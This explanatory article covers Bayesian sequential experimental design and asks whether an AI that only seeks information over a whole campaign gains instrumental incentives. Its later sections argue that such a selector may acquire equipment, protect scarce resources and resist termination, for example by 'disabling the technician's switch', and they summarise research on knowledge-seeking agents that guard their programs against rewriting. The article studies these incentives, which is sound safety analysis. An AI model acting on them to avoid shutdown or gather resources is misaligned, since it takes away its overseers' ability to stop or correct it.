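# Instrumental incentives of AI systems that choose experiments to maximize information over a whole campaign

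## What does it mean to choose experiments for the information gained over a whole campaign?

An experiment selector is a system that decides which experiment to run next, given the results so far. The idea comes from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics in which the designer states what is unknown, predicts what each available experiment would show, and picks the one whose result should reduce the uncertainty most. Most experiments come in series, so the designer also has to decide how far ahead the selector should plan. It can maximize the information from the next experiment alone, or the total from all remaining experiments. Maximizing the total can favor a step that yields no immediate information, such as repairing an instrument. This raises the question of whether a system whose only objective is to learn would also gather equipment, keep its experiments from ending,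 or interfere with what it will later observe.

The answer matters for proposals to build AI that does science without goals of its own, such as Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI. If trying to learn as much as possible over time already gives a system reasons to act on the world, then leaving out every other goal does not make it passive.

### A laboratory with few tests to spend

Laboratory scientists can usually run only a small fraction of the possible experiments. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (Reyes and Powell, 2020) reports that a single experiment can take anywhere from five minutes, on a robotic system, to a month. It describes a search for cancer drugs with 100,000 or more candidate molecules and a budget for 40 or 50 tests. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from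 drug formulation in which 12 variables are each set either high or low, so trying every combination would take 4,096 runs.

A smaller laboratory with eight batches of a reagent is enough to show the arithmetic. Exactly one batch is contaminated, and at the start each is equally likely to be the one. A robot can mix samples from any of the batches and run an assay on the mixture, which comes out positive if the contaminated batch is in it. The unknown quantity is called the target and written θ. In this example, θ is the identity of the contaminated batch. A campaign is a sequence of experiments on the same target.

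### Expected information gain

Before any assay, the selector has a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the target. After a result, the selector updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of values under which the result was relatively likely. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. It is calculated as H = −Σ p log₂ p and measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Eight equally likely batches have an entropy of 3 bits, because three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to single one out. (Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a result has moved the probabilities. It is the average of log₂(posterior/prior), weighted by the posterior probabilities.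 It is never negative, and it is zero if the result leaves the probabilities unchanged.

If the robot tests one batch by itself, the assay is positive with probability 1/8, which ends the search and gains all 3 bits. With probability 7/8 it is negative, seven batches remain, and the entropy falls only to 2.81 bits, a gain of 0.19. The average, called the expected information gain, is 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19, or 0.54 bits. If the robot pools four batches instead, four candidates remain whatever the result, and the entropy falls to 2 bits, so the expected gain is 1 bit. A selector that maximizes expected gain therefore picks the pool, although the single test could yield more. *JADAI* (Bracher, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this expected gain from the realized gain, which nobody can compute until the result is in and so cannot guide the choice.

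The measure goes back to Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, who built it on Claude Shannon's work and applied it to experiments whose purpose is knowledge of the world and not some particular decision. For an experiment ξ with outcome y, it is the mutual information between target and outcome:

I(θ; y | ξ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, ξ)] = H(y | ξ) − E[H(y | θ, ξ)]

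where E stands for the average over what might happen. The left-hand difference is the one just worked out, uncertainty about the target before the test minus average uncertainty after it. The right-hand difference gives the same number from the other side: how unpredictable the outcome is now, minus how unpredictable it would remain if the target were known. An outcome that is random for reasons unrelated to the target therefore earns nothing. Let the assay give the wrong answer one time in ten, for instance. The pooled test is still a coin toss in advance, worth 1 bit of unpredictability, but 0.47 bits of that are assay error, and the expected gain shrinks to 0.53.

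For a single result, the divergence and the drop in entropy can differ. A surprising result may leave the probabilities more spread out than before, so that the drop in entropy is negative while the divergence is positive. The two are equal when averaged over outcomes, so researchers use whichever is more convenient.

In 1979 Bernardo observed that scientists often have no clear idea how useful their results will be, and showed that maximizing expected information is a special case of maximizing expected utility, given a suitable choice of decision space and a reasonable constraint on the utility function. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, give a practical argument for maximizing information when experimenters have no specific use in mind. They argue that the divergence should serve a broad range of later estimation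 tasks, and that it does not change when the target is expressed in different units. They consider other objectives entirely reasonable when there is a specific use.

All of these averages come from the selector's own model, which supplies both the probabilities of the target and the predicted outcomes. Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Step-DAD*, call this a double reliance, since the same model generates the simulated results and then scores them. If the model is wrong about how the apparatus behaves, an experiment with a high expected gain can yield little information.

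### The total over a campaign

Let h_T be the record of a campaign of T experiments, listing every design and outcome in order. A policy is a rule for choosing the next experiment based on the record so far. The total information of the campaign is I(θ; h_T), the mutual information between the target θ and the record h_T. It depends on the policy because the policy determines which records can arise.

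Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, proved that this total is the expected sum of the gains of the individual steps:

I(θ; h_T) = E[G₁ + G₂ + … + G_T]

Here G_t is the expected information gain of experiment number t, computed from the probabilities updated on the earlier results. The equation is called the chain rule in information theory. It holds because each step's gain is the entropy before the step minus the average entropy after it. When the gains are added, the intermediate entropies cancel, leaving the starting entropy minus the average final entropy.

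Two single-batch tests, one after the other, confirm this. The first gives an expected 0.54 bits. With probability 7/8 it leaves seven batches, and a second test then gives an expected 0.59 bits. Otherwise there is nothing left to find. The second test therefore gives 0.52 bits on average, for a total of 1.06. We can also get this total from the final entropy. With probability 3/4 both tests miss and six batches remain, so the final entropy averages 1.94 bits, which is 1.06 less than the initial 3 bits.

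A designer can reward the selector after each experiment for what that experiment taught, or once at the end for the distance between the first prior and the last posterior. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (Shen and Huan, 2021) proves that every policy has the same expected total reward under both schemes. A selector rewarded after each experiment is therefore not made short-sighted, as long as it maximizes the sum of its rewards. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (Lim, Novoseller and colleagues, 2022) reports that a selector trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error on simulated campaigns, learned faster when it was rewarded after each experiment.

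The sum can also be split at any point in the campaign, and Hedman and colleagues wrote it as the information gathered up to that point plus the expected information from the later steps. Later choices cannot change the information already gathered, so the best policy from that point on is the one that maximizes the expected information still to come. A campaign-level selector therefore maximizes expected information gain summed over all remaining experiments. A one-step selector, called greedy or myopic in the literature, maximizes only the expected gain of the next experiment.

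### Belief state and physical state

A selector that plans ahead has to track both a belief state and a physical state. The belief state is its current probabilities over the target. The physical state is everything in the world that affects which later experiments are possible and what they will show. Reyes and Powell give the configuration of the machinery and the materials on hand as examples of physical state.

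*Optimal experimental design* (2024), a survey by Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, explains why a planner sometimes needs to know both the physical state and the current beliefs. If an experiment's result depends on earlier experiments as well as on the target, two laboratories with identical beliefs can have different prospects. The survey's standard example of a physical state is the position of a moving sensor. In a richer example, the planner chooses the shape of an obstacle, puts it into a flowing fluid with unknown properties, and measures the wake. The planner then chooses where on that obstacle to mount a pressure sensor, so the second experiment uses an object produced by the first choice.

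Many methods in this literature do not account for how one experiment can change the system that the next one examines. Foster and colleagues assumed that each outcome depends only on the target and the current design, which is reasonable for their example of a political survey. Lim and colleagues dropped this assumption because experiments in robotics and biology often cause such changes.

Looking ahead can increase the information gained even when there is no physical state to change. Foster and colleagues illustrate this with two cuts that should divide a line into segments of equal length. A one-step rule makes the first cut in the middle and the second at a quarter or three quarters, but the correct cuts are at one third and two thirds. Suppose an unknown point is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, and the segment containing it is revealed only after both cuts. The even division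 then yields 1.58 bits of information, compared with 1.50 for the one-step rule. The improvement comes entirely from choosing the cuts together, since they change only the selector's records. A selector has a reason to prepare, acquire or protect something only if its model includes a physical state that its actions can change.

### The Bellman equation and its one-step truncation

The standard way to write down planning of this kind is the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming. Let b be the belief state, s the physical state, and Vₙ(b, s) the most information a selector can expect with n experiments left. Then

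Vₙ(b, s) = max over ξ of E[ G(ξ) + Vₙ₋₁(b′, s′) ], with V₀ = 0

where G(ξ) is the information gained from experiment ξ, and b′ and s′ are the belief and physical states after it. To evaluate the equation one works backwards: find the best last experiment for every situation that might arise, then the best second-to-last experiment given those values, and so on to the present.

Delete the term Vₙ₋₁ and what remains is

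max over ξ of E[ G(ξ) ]

which is the one-step selector. Huan and Marzouk obtain greedy design in exactly this way, as a truncation of the full problem. As *PASOA* (2024), a paper on a sampling-based design method, puts it, the one-step rule chooses each design "as if it was the last one". The physical state still changes under a one-step selector, and later experiments still inherit the result. The change just carries no weight in the choice that caused it. (The engineering term "one-step lookahead" is a trap here, because it usually refers to a method that keeps an estimate of Vₙ₋₁ and so remains a campaign-level method.)

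The eight-batch example shows what the deleted term does. Suppose the assay has drifted and gives a wrong result one time in ten. The robot can use one of its experimental slots to recalibrate, which gives no information about the batches but makes every later assay exact. A pooled test of four batches yields 0.53 bits before calibration and 1 bit after it, and the robot can choose successive pools so that the tests are not redundant.

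| Slots left | Testing throughout, no calibration | Calibrating first, then testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 1.06 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1.59 bits | 2 bits |
| 4 | under 2.13 bits | 3 bits |

A one-step selector compares 0.53 with 0 and never calibrates, however long the campaign. A campaign-level selector calibrates if it has three or more slots, but with only two it tests without calibrating. The survey by Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk makes the general point that the right experiment can depend on how many remain, even when the belief and physical states are identical.

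Shen and Huan ran a simulation with the same structure. A vehicle with a chemical sensor searches a square area for the source of a plume and may take two measurements. In one version the source switches on only after the first measurement, so the first reading is always empty. The corners are the best places for the second measurement, but the vehicle starts at the center and can cover at most half the distance to a corner in a single move. Under the policy trained on the whole campaign, the vehicle moved toward a corner straight away, despite a penalty for movement. Under the greedy policy, it stayed at the center for the first measurement and then could not reach a corner for the second. Over 10,000 simulated campaigns, the mean score, measured as information in nats minus the movement penalty, was 0.615 for the campaign policy and 0.552 for the greedy one. Without the penalty, a one-step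 selector would have had no basis for choosing where to take the first measurement, since every position offered zero information.

Another version of the task isolates information gain better because it has no penalty for moving. A growing wind carries the plume toward one corner, so the best place for an early reading is far from the best place for a late one. Here the campaign policy gathered 1.94 bits on average and the greedy policy 1.70. A third policy, which fixed both positions in advance and ignored the first reading, gathered 1.82, more than the greedy policy, which adapted to the first reading but didn't plan ahead.

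### Why the best campaign policy never does worse

The best campaign-level policy always yields at least as much expected total information as the one-step selector. The one-step selector is itself a policy, a rule from states to experiments, so it is among the candidates over which the campaign-level problem takes its maximum. Shen and Huan say the inequality "follows trivially", which is true once their theorem has established that the one-step selector's expected gains at each step add up to its expected total for the campaign.

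The guarantee has limits. It allows ties. With a working assay, for example, splitting the eight batches in half each time is both the greedy choice and the best plan. It also holds only on average, and Shen and Huan show individual campaigns in which the greedy vehicle happened to end up better informed. That average uses the selector's model, so a planner with a bad model of its laboratory may prepare for experiments that turn out to be useless.

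In practice, researchers usually cannot compute the best policy, because the number of possible sequences of designs and outcomes grows exponentially with the length of the campaign. This is why the one-step rule became the conventional method. Since about 2016 researchers have approximated the best policy, lately by training neural networks on simulated campaigns, and Lejeune Herman and colleagues and Bracher and colleagues both published campaign-trained selectors in 2026. These approximations are not guaranteed to perform well. *PASOA* reports that planning methods are more complex than greedy ones and do not always perform better, and Hedman and colleagues note that a network trained in advance for every possible record may do poorly on the one that occurs. The theorem therefore describes what the campaign objective favors, but how strongly a given system acts on it depends on how well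 its training has solved the problem.

### Instrumental incentives

The campaign-level selector calibrates the assay because calibration makes later tests more informative, even though the formula for total information has no term for calibration. This is an instrumental incentive, which is a reason to bring about something that the objective doesn't include but that helps achieve it.

Under the Bellman equation, an action that gives up some information now is worthwhile if it raises Vₙ₋₁ by more than it gives up. With three slots left, calibrating gives up the 0.53 bits that a test would have brought, but it raises the value of the other two slots from 1.06 bits to 2, a gain of 0.94. Comparing these two amounts is enough to make the selector calibrate, without any desire for a good instrument or separate drive to maintain its equipment. The incentive is limited to the actions the selector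 can choose and the consequences its model includes. The vehicle in the plume simulation could choose only displacements, so the result doesn't show whether a selector with wider options would, for example, order a second vehicle.

A campaign-level selector with wider options could plausibly have four instrumental incentives, including preparation and acquisition. Preparation means taking a step, such as calibration, that yields little or no information now but makes later experiments more informative. Acquisition would extend this to things the laboratory lacks, such as a second instrument, more reagent, or access to a better-equipped site. Each of these could give the selector more experiments to choose from.

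A selector that maximizes information over a whole campaign may have an instrumental incentive to avoid termination, because it can gain more information only by running more experiments. Termination here means any event after which the selector can run no more informative experiments, whether a person shuts it down, the apparatus breaks or someone withdraws its access. If informative experiments remain, the campaign objective assigns a positive value to continuing and zero to having stopped. Whether this gives the selector a reason to resist termination depends on whether any available action affects the chance of being stopped, and on how much information it would give up by taking that action.

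The remaining candidate is observation shaping, which means acting to change what one will later observe, whether or not this helps to learn the target. A robot shapes its observations if it adds a dye that makes contaminated samples show up more clearly, or if it alters the detector until every sample reads positive. The dye makes the outcome depend more closely on which batch is bad, whereas the altered detector makes the outcome perfectly predictable, so its mutual information with the target is zero bits when the selector's model includes the alteration.

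## When is it worth spending an experiment on preparation or equipment?

Recalibrating the drifting assay became worthwhile only once the robot had three slots left. Building an instrument the laboratory lacks poses the same problem, because it uses a step that could have gone to a test. Whether building it is worthwhile depends mostly on how many steps remain and how much is left to learn.

### A laboratory with four unknown bits

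Suppose the target θ is the setting of four hidden switches. Each is on or off with equal probability, independently of the others, so the initial uncertainty is 4 bits. At each step the robot can either run a basic test, which reads one switch without error, or build an instrument. Building the instrument yields no information, but the robot can use it at every later step to read up to three unread switches.

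| Steps left | Testing throughout | Building first, then measuring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 2 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| 3 | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| 4 | 4 bits | 4 bits |

A one-step selector never builds, because at each step it compares 1 bit for the basic test with 0 bits for building, however many steps remain. The campaign-level selector also counts the value of the later steps. With two steps left, building gives up 1 bit from the test but raises the value of the last step from 1 bit to 3, so the selector builds. With four steps left, building still gives up 1 bit, but it raises the value of the other three steps only from 3 bits to 4, so the two plans tie.

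In a three-step campaign, the robot can also get 4 bits by reading one switch, building, and then reading the other three. An observer who saw only the first step could not tell this selector from a one-step selector.

The same arithmetic gives a general threshold. Suppose preparation takes b steps and multiplies the information from each later step by m. In units of one ordinary test, a campaign of n steps yields n without preparation and m(n − b) with it, so preparation wins when

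n > bm / (m − 1)

For the instrument, b is 1 and m is 3, so n must exceed 1.5 and two steps are enough. Recalibrating the assay raised the yield of a test from 0.53 bits to 1, so m is about 1.88 and n must exceed 2.13, which is why three slots were needed. An improvement of only 10% would need a campaign of at least 12 steps. The formula assumes that there is enough left to learn. With only four switches, building first has no advantage in a four-step campaign, because testing throughout also reveals all four. With a hundred switches and ten steps, testing throughout would yield 10 bits and building first would yield 27.

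The build might also fail. If it succeeds with probability p, and the robot falls back on the basic test when it fails, then building with two steps left yields 1 + 2p bits on average. This is more than two basic tests would yield if p is above one half. The selector has to estimate p itself, so an overconfident selector builds too often.

### What has to carry over from one step to the next

Building the instrument is worthwhile because it is still available at the next step. If someone dismantled it after every step, building it would be worthless in a campaign of any length.

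In general, preparation is worth a step only if it changes what later steps can do. This follows from the Bellman equation, in which a step affects later ones only through the belief state and the physical state it leaves behind. If no available action changes the physical state, an action that yields no information leaves the selector where it started, with one step fewer. Such an action can never do better than a test, because the selector could run the test, ignore the result and be no worse off. When the physical state can't be changed, planning ahead only coordinates the tests, as with the two cuts that divide a line.

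Planning tests together can still matter. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) describes two random bits and a target that is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Reading either bit alone gives no information about the target, but reading both determines it. A selector that looks only one step ahead initially assigns each bit a value of zero, so it postpones reading either one as long as any other test is expected to yield some information.

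In many laboratories, though, the loss from choosing tests one at a time is limited. Krause and Guestrin proved that tests have diminishing returns if their outcomes are independent of one another once the target is known. Adding the most informative test each time then produces a set with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size. That theorem covers sets of tests chosen in advance. For error-free tests chosen in response to results, *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) bounds the expected cost of a greedy rule that splits the remaining possibilities as evenly as it can. That cost is at most ln(1/p) + 1 times the expected cost of the best plan, where p is the probability of the least likely possibility. For eight equally likely batches, the factor is about 3.1.

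Neither guarantee holds once an action can change the laboratory. In the four-switch laboratory with two steps left, the one-step selector gets 2 bits out of a possible 3. With a hundred switches and an instrument that reads fifty at a time, it would get 2 bits out of a possible 50. A better instrument would widen the gap further, so the selector is not guaranteed any fixed fraction of the possible information.

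### Saving a scarce sample

Looking ahead can also make a selector save a scarce resource for later. Suppose again that one of eight batches is contaminated, and that the laboratory has a pooled assay that makes no errors. It now also has a single dose of a rare reagent. Applying the dose to four batches shows which of them is contaminated, or that none is. The robot has two steps.

Using the dose first yields 2 bits on average. Half the time it finds the batch and gains all 3 bits, and otherwise it leaves four candidates, a gain of 1 bit. A pooled test yields only 1 bit, so the one-step selector uses the dose first. If the dose misses, the robot has only the pooled test to use on the remaining four candidates, so the expected total is 2.5 bits. The campaign-level selector starts with the pooled test, which narrows the field to four, and then applies the dose to those four. It always finds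 the contaminated batch and gains the full 3 bits.

It waits only because doses are scarce. With two doses, the robot could apply one to each half of the batches and also reach 3 bits, and the one-step selector would do as well as the planner.

Unlike a one-step selector, the campaign-level selector counts the value of having the unused dose available later. Losing the dose after the first test would cut the expected total from 3 bits to 2, so the selector has an instrumental incentive to protect it if any of its actions can do so. How far such incentives extend to resources in general is a question for theorems about power.

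### What a cost term changes

Designers often include the cost of experiments in the objective, most simply by subtracting it at some exchange rate between cost and bits. Suppose the materials for the instrument cost the equivalent of c bits. With two or three steps left, building has an advantage of 1 bit before this cost is subtracted, so the campaign-level selector builds if c is below 1. With four steps left, the two options tie, so any charge for materials favors testing. A charge for every step instead favors building, because a robot with the instrument finishes in three steps and can stop. A mild preference for early results also favors building. If information loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay, building first is worth 3.51 bits and testing throughout is worth 3.44.

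None of these terms would lead a one-step selector to build an instrument, unless the designer lists building and measuring together as a single experiment. Dividing expected information by cost does not change this. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for choosing which measurements to buy before classifying a case, such as which medical tests to order for a patient. All the one-step methods it compares pick the measurement with the most expected information per unit of cost. An instrument that yields no information when it is built has a ratio of zero, whatever its cost.

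Schütz and colleagues distinguish a soft budget, which subtracts costs from the score, from a hard budget, which caps the total cost. A hard budget creates a physical state even when the apparatus never changes, because money spent on one test is no longer available for the next. A planner therefore has the same reason to save money as to save reagent.

In the eight-batch example, a designer cannot make a one-step selector save the reagent for the second step by attaching a fixed penalty to its use. The dose yields 2 bits and the pooled test 1 at both the first and second steps. If the penalty is below 1 bit, the selector uses the dose immediately. If it is above 1 bit, the selector never uses the dose and ends with 2 bits, less than it would have had with no penalty. The penalty would have to be above 1 bit at the first step and below 1 bit at the second. To set it correctly, the designer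 would have to work out what the dose is worth later, which is the calculation that the one-step rule leaves out.

### Simulations with a moving sensor

Huan and Marzouk used a simulated vehicle with a chemical sensor to compare the one-step rule with planning. The vehicle and the plume move along a line, and the goal is to locate the plume's source, whose position has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The vehicle starts at 5.5 and takes two readings, moving at most 3 units before each. Its score falls by a fixed amount for each reading and by a further amount that grows with the square of the distance moved. The air is calm until the first reading, and then a wind carries the plume 10 units to the right before the second.

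The greedy policy generally drove left toward the plume, took its reading, and then had to chase the plume right. The campaign policy generally drove right from the start, to be well placed when the plume arrived. Over 1,000 simulated campaigns, the mean score (information in nats minus costs) was 0.15 for the campaign policy and 0.07 for the greedy one, each with a standard error of 0.02. Huan and Marzouk point to the cost of chasing the plume as a reason for the gap, so it reflects saved travel as well as better information.

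A second version, with the same wind, is closer to acquiring equipment. The vehicle also carries a precise sensor, with a noise variance of 0.25 instead of 4, but can use it only once the variance of the selector's beliefs has fallen from 4 to below 3. The campaign policy now drove left first, despite the larger penalty for that move, because a good early reading could unlock the precise sensor for the second reading. It unlocked the sensor in about 55% of campaigns, compared with 8% for a plan that fixed both moves in advance. The mean scores were 0.26 for the campaign policy and 0.15 for the fixed plan.

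The campaign policy changed direction because it could now reach a better instrument, even though its objective contained no term for instruments. We can learn less about the one-step rule from this comparison, because Huan and Marzouk did not run that rule in this version. A greedy vehicle would also have gone left first, since the first reading uses the coarse sensor and the calculation is the same as before, and it would have unlocked the precise sensor by accident.

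Shen and Huan isolated preparation more cleanly in the case where the source is off during the first reading. The campaign policy had a higher mean score there, but its scores varied widely. In one campaign they illustrate, the early move lowered the score by 0.040, and the final score was 2.941, against 2.022 for the greedy vehicle. But the campaign policy also had more very low scores, because it sent the vehicle toward the top right corner before it had any information about the source, which was sometimes far from there.

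The largest case allows four readings and adds two unknowns, the width and strength of the source. The campaign policy averaged 3.435, the greedy policy 3.057, and a plan fixed in advance 2.856. In the plotted campaigns, the campaign policy's first reading narrowed the plausible source positions to a half circle, while the greedy policy's left a full circle. This gave the campaign policy a clearer direction for its next move. The fixed plan came last here, although it had beaten the greedy policy in the two-reading case with a growing wind. With more readings to respond to, adapting to results helped more than planning ahead without adapting.

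Some problems require planning ahead but not adapting to results. *Optimal Experimental Design of a Moving Sensor for Linear Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Aretz, Lynn and colleagues, 2025) plans a sensor's entire route through a simulated city with a spreading pollutant, around obstacles and within limits on how the sensor can move. Because the model is linear with Gaussian noise, the final uncertainty depends on the route and not on the readings, so the route can be fixed before the sensor sets out.

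How well a selector prepares also depends on its training. In a version with four readings, Huan and Marzouk deliberately trained a first policy on campaigns that covered only a narrow range of moves, and it scored −1.20. After one round of retraining, mostly on campaigns the policy had generated, the score rose to 0.65. A poorly trained selector may thus fail to prepare even when its objective favors preparation.

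### Language models trained to look ahead

The vehicles could choose only where to move next, and their designers gave them an explicit model of the plume. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could learn to look ahead if it was rewarded for information. They trained models to choose questions and tests, using rewards based on the expected information from either one step or several.

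The multi-step reward made a large difference in a diagnosis task adapted from Cube-NM, a test problem that Schütz and colleagues designed to show the limits of one-step selection. A patient has one of 32 diseases and is in one of three contexts, which are equally likely and unrelated to the disease. There are 24 disease tests in three blocks of eight, and the context determines which block is informative. One further test gives no information about the disease but reveals the context, and therefore which block to use.

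Kriz and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, once with a one-step reward and once with a two-step reward, without telling it which test revealed the context. The model learned to run the context test first almost every time under the two-step reward, but favored a disease test under the one-step reward. They then measured how often the results were enough to identify the disease.

| Tests run | One-step reward | Two-step reward |
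|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

The 3.1% after one test is the chance of guessing the right disease out of 32. These figures come from one training run per reward, so they show that a model can learn this behavior but not how reliably it does.

The context test changes what the selector knows but not the patient's condition. To handle it, the belief state has to cover the context as well as the disease. Preparatory tests like this can matter as much as building equipment. *Near-optimal* guarantees for the greedy rule do not apply, because the shared context links the test outcomes even when the disease is known. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) restates a theorem that, in the error-free version of Cube-NM, the one-step policy's cost grows in proportion to the number of contexts, while the planning policy's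 cost stays constant.

Kriz and colleagues' result is evidence that a multi-step information reward can teach a model to take a step that yields no immediate information. A repair or calibration would also be rewarded through later tests, so the same training would plausibly teach a model to prepare equipment. But Kriz and colleagues did not include any actions that change the world, such as repairs.

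The gains were much smaller in Twenty Questions, where the model identifies a hidden animal from answers of yes, no or maybe. Starting from 180 positions in games with animals not used as training targets, a model trained on a two-step reward gained slightly less information from its first question than one trained on a one-step reward, but 0.0116 nats more per question over three questions. The one-step model averaged 0.330 nats per question over whole games, so the improvement was a few percent. Extending the training reward to three steps brought no further gain over the same three questions (0.0080 nats).

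Planning can add little in this game because there is often a question that splits the remaining animals fairly evenly. Looking ahead still changed the choice of question. In simulated games with the larger model GPT-5, the candidate question that gave the most immediate information was also the best over the next two to five questions in only about 20–40% of early positions. Choosing the first question for its value over three steps left an average of 18.0 possible animals after three questions, compared with 20.3 when it was chosen for its value over one step.

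## Does valuing future information give a reason to keep the campaign running?

A calibrated assay or an unused dose of reagent is useful to a selector only while it can still run experiments. A campaign-level selector may therefore have a reason to use a step to stay in operation, just as it uses one for calibration.

### A step that only removes risk

Suppose each test reveals one bit of the answer to a large question, and after every step there is a 10% chance that the campaign ends permanently. The selector can also spend a step securing the campaign, which yields no information but removes the risk at once. If it never does so, it reaches the second test with probability 0.9 and the third with probability 0.81. Five steps then yield 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 4.10 bits on average, while securing the campaign first yields 4 bits for certain.

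| Steps left | Testing throughout | Securing first, then testing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.90 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 4.10 bits | 4 bits |
| 6 | 4.69 bits | 5 bits |
| 10 | 6.51 bits | 9 bits |
| 20 | 8.78 bits | 19 bits |

With five steps left the selector tests throughout, and with six it secures. A one-step selector never does.

The gap grows with the length of the campaign, because testing throughout yields at most 10 bits on average at this level of risk. At a lower risk of 1% per step, securing yields more information on average from 15 steps on, and at 0.1%, from 46 steps on. The 0.1% risk is a hundred times smaller than the original risk, but it raises the threshold less than eightfold.

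To put this into the Bellman equation, let s(ξ) be the probability that the campaign survives step ξ. A stopped campaign yields nothing further, so

Vₙ = max over ξ of E[ G(ξ) + s(ξ) Vₙ₋₁ ]

An action that raises the chance of survival by some amount is worth that amount times Vₙ₋₁, the information still to come. The equation does not include the cause of the danger, which could be a failing pump or a technician who may switch the system off. Securing could therefore mean installing a backup pump or disabling the technician's switch. The selector would compare such actions only by how many bits they give up and how much they change s.

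Even a one-step selector has a reason to avoid a hazard that could strike before the next reading, because such a hazard lowers the expected information of that reading. In *A decentralized control policy for adaptive information gathering in hazardous environments*, Dames, Schwager and colleagues (2012) designed a policy of this general kind for simulated robots that search for targets among hazards at unknown positions. The robots follow the gradient of mutual information, and the calculation accounts for hazards that would make them fail.

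A selector that values survival for the sake of information can still risk its laboratory when few steps remain. Suppose it has secured its campaign and gets a single chance to run a test that yields three bits but then has a 50% chance of destroying the laboratory. Ordinary testing yields one bit per step. With ten steps left, the risky test leads to 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5 bits on average, against 10 for ordinary testing, so the selector declines. With three steps left, the risky test leads to 4 bits on average, against 3, so the selector accepts. A one-step selector would run the test in both cases.

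### Agents that seek only knowledge

Researchers in universal artificial intelligence study the same objective on a much larger scale. Their central model is AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers can prove theorems about it.

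*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaces the reward with knowledge. The resulting agent needs no teacher to provide rewards, and its only goal is to explore its world. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), such agents differ from a reward-maximizing Bayesian agent only in their utility functions.

The early, entropy-seeking version seeks observations it could not have predicted. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) defines its utility as u(h) = −ρ(h), where h is the history of actions and observations and ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all environments consistent with that history. An observation consistent with few environments rules out all the others, so ρ(h) falls and utility rises. The agent counts only the utility a fixed number of steps ahead, so it will accept uninformative steps along the way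 if they lead to more knowledge at the end.

Unpredictability is a good measure of learning when every possible environment is deterministic, but not when some observations are noise. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) therefore defines a version called KL-KSA that maximizes expected information gain, and shows that it does not count noise as information.

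KL-KSA is a campaign-level selector whose target θ is the identity of the environment itself. Switching off a laboratory selector that is identifying which of eight batches is contaminated loses at most 3 bits of information. Switching off an agent that is learning how its whole environment works usually loses far more, though the amount shrinks as the agent learns.

### Mortal agents

In the standard theory, nothing can stop an agent, because its program runs outside the environment. Ring and Orseau put the program inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. The agent in effect dies if the environment replaces its program with another, such as a "simpleton" that always takes the same action. To see which agents would try to avoid this, they defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 while its program is unaltered and 0 otherwise.

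They argue that a reward-seeking agent able to overwrite its own inputs can behave exactly like the survival agent. Once it gives itself the maximum reward, only the loss of its program can lower its score. The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from inputs it has written itself, so it keeps interacting with the outside world. But it also tries to keep its program intact, because the simpleton would not choose informative actions.

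Ring and Orseau also argue that the knowledge-seeker does not reduce to a survival agent. They consider a simpler, related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If a rewritten agent receives only predictable inputs, this agent must survive intact to be surprised. But survival is not enough, because an intact agent can stay where nothing surprises it.

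A survival agent would refuse to run the three-bit test in the example even at the last step, when the knowledge-seeker has nothing to lose by running it. Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which one action deletes the survival agent's program for a single step and then restores it. After enough experience of this, the survival agent never tries that action again, even if it has since become harmless. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make the knowledge-seeker only "somewhat more timorous".

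Ring and Orseau support these claims with arguments and give full proofs only where they can. Their argument about survival uses a simplified agent in place of the knowledge-seeker, and it assumes that the world becomes predictable once the environment has rewritten the agent. If surprising observations kept arriving after the rewrite, an agent that seeks surprise would have less reason to protect its program. The securing calculation doesn't need this assumption, because in it a stopped campaign yields zero bits by definition.

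### Known traps and unknown ones

Orseau and colleagues also showed that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. When a trap leaves nothing to learn, the agent avoids it because falling in makes every later step worth zero, just as termination does. The result concerns an agent that starts with a prior over a countable class of possible environments, which may be random, and plans optimally given its beliefs.

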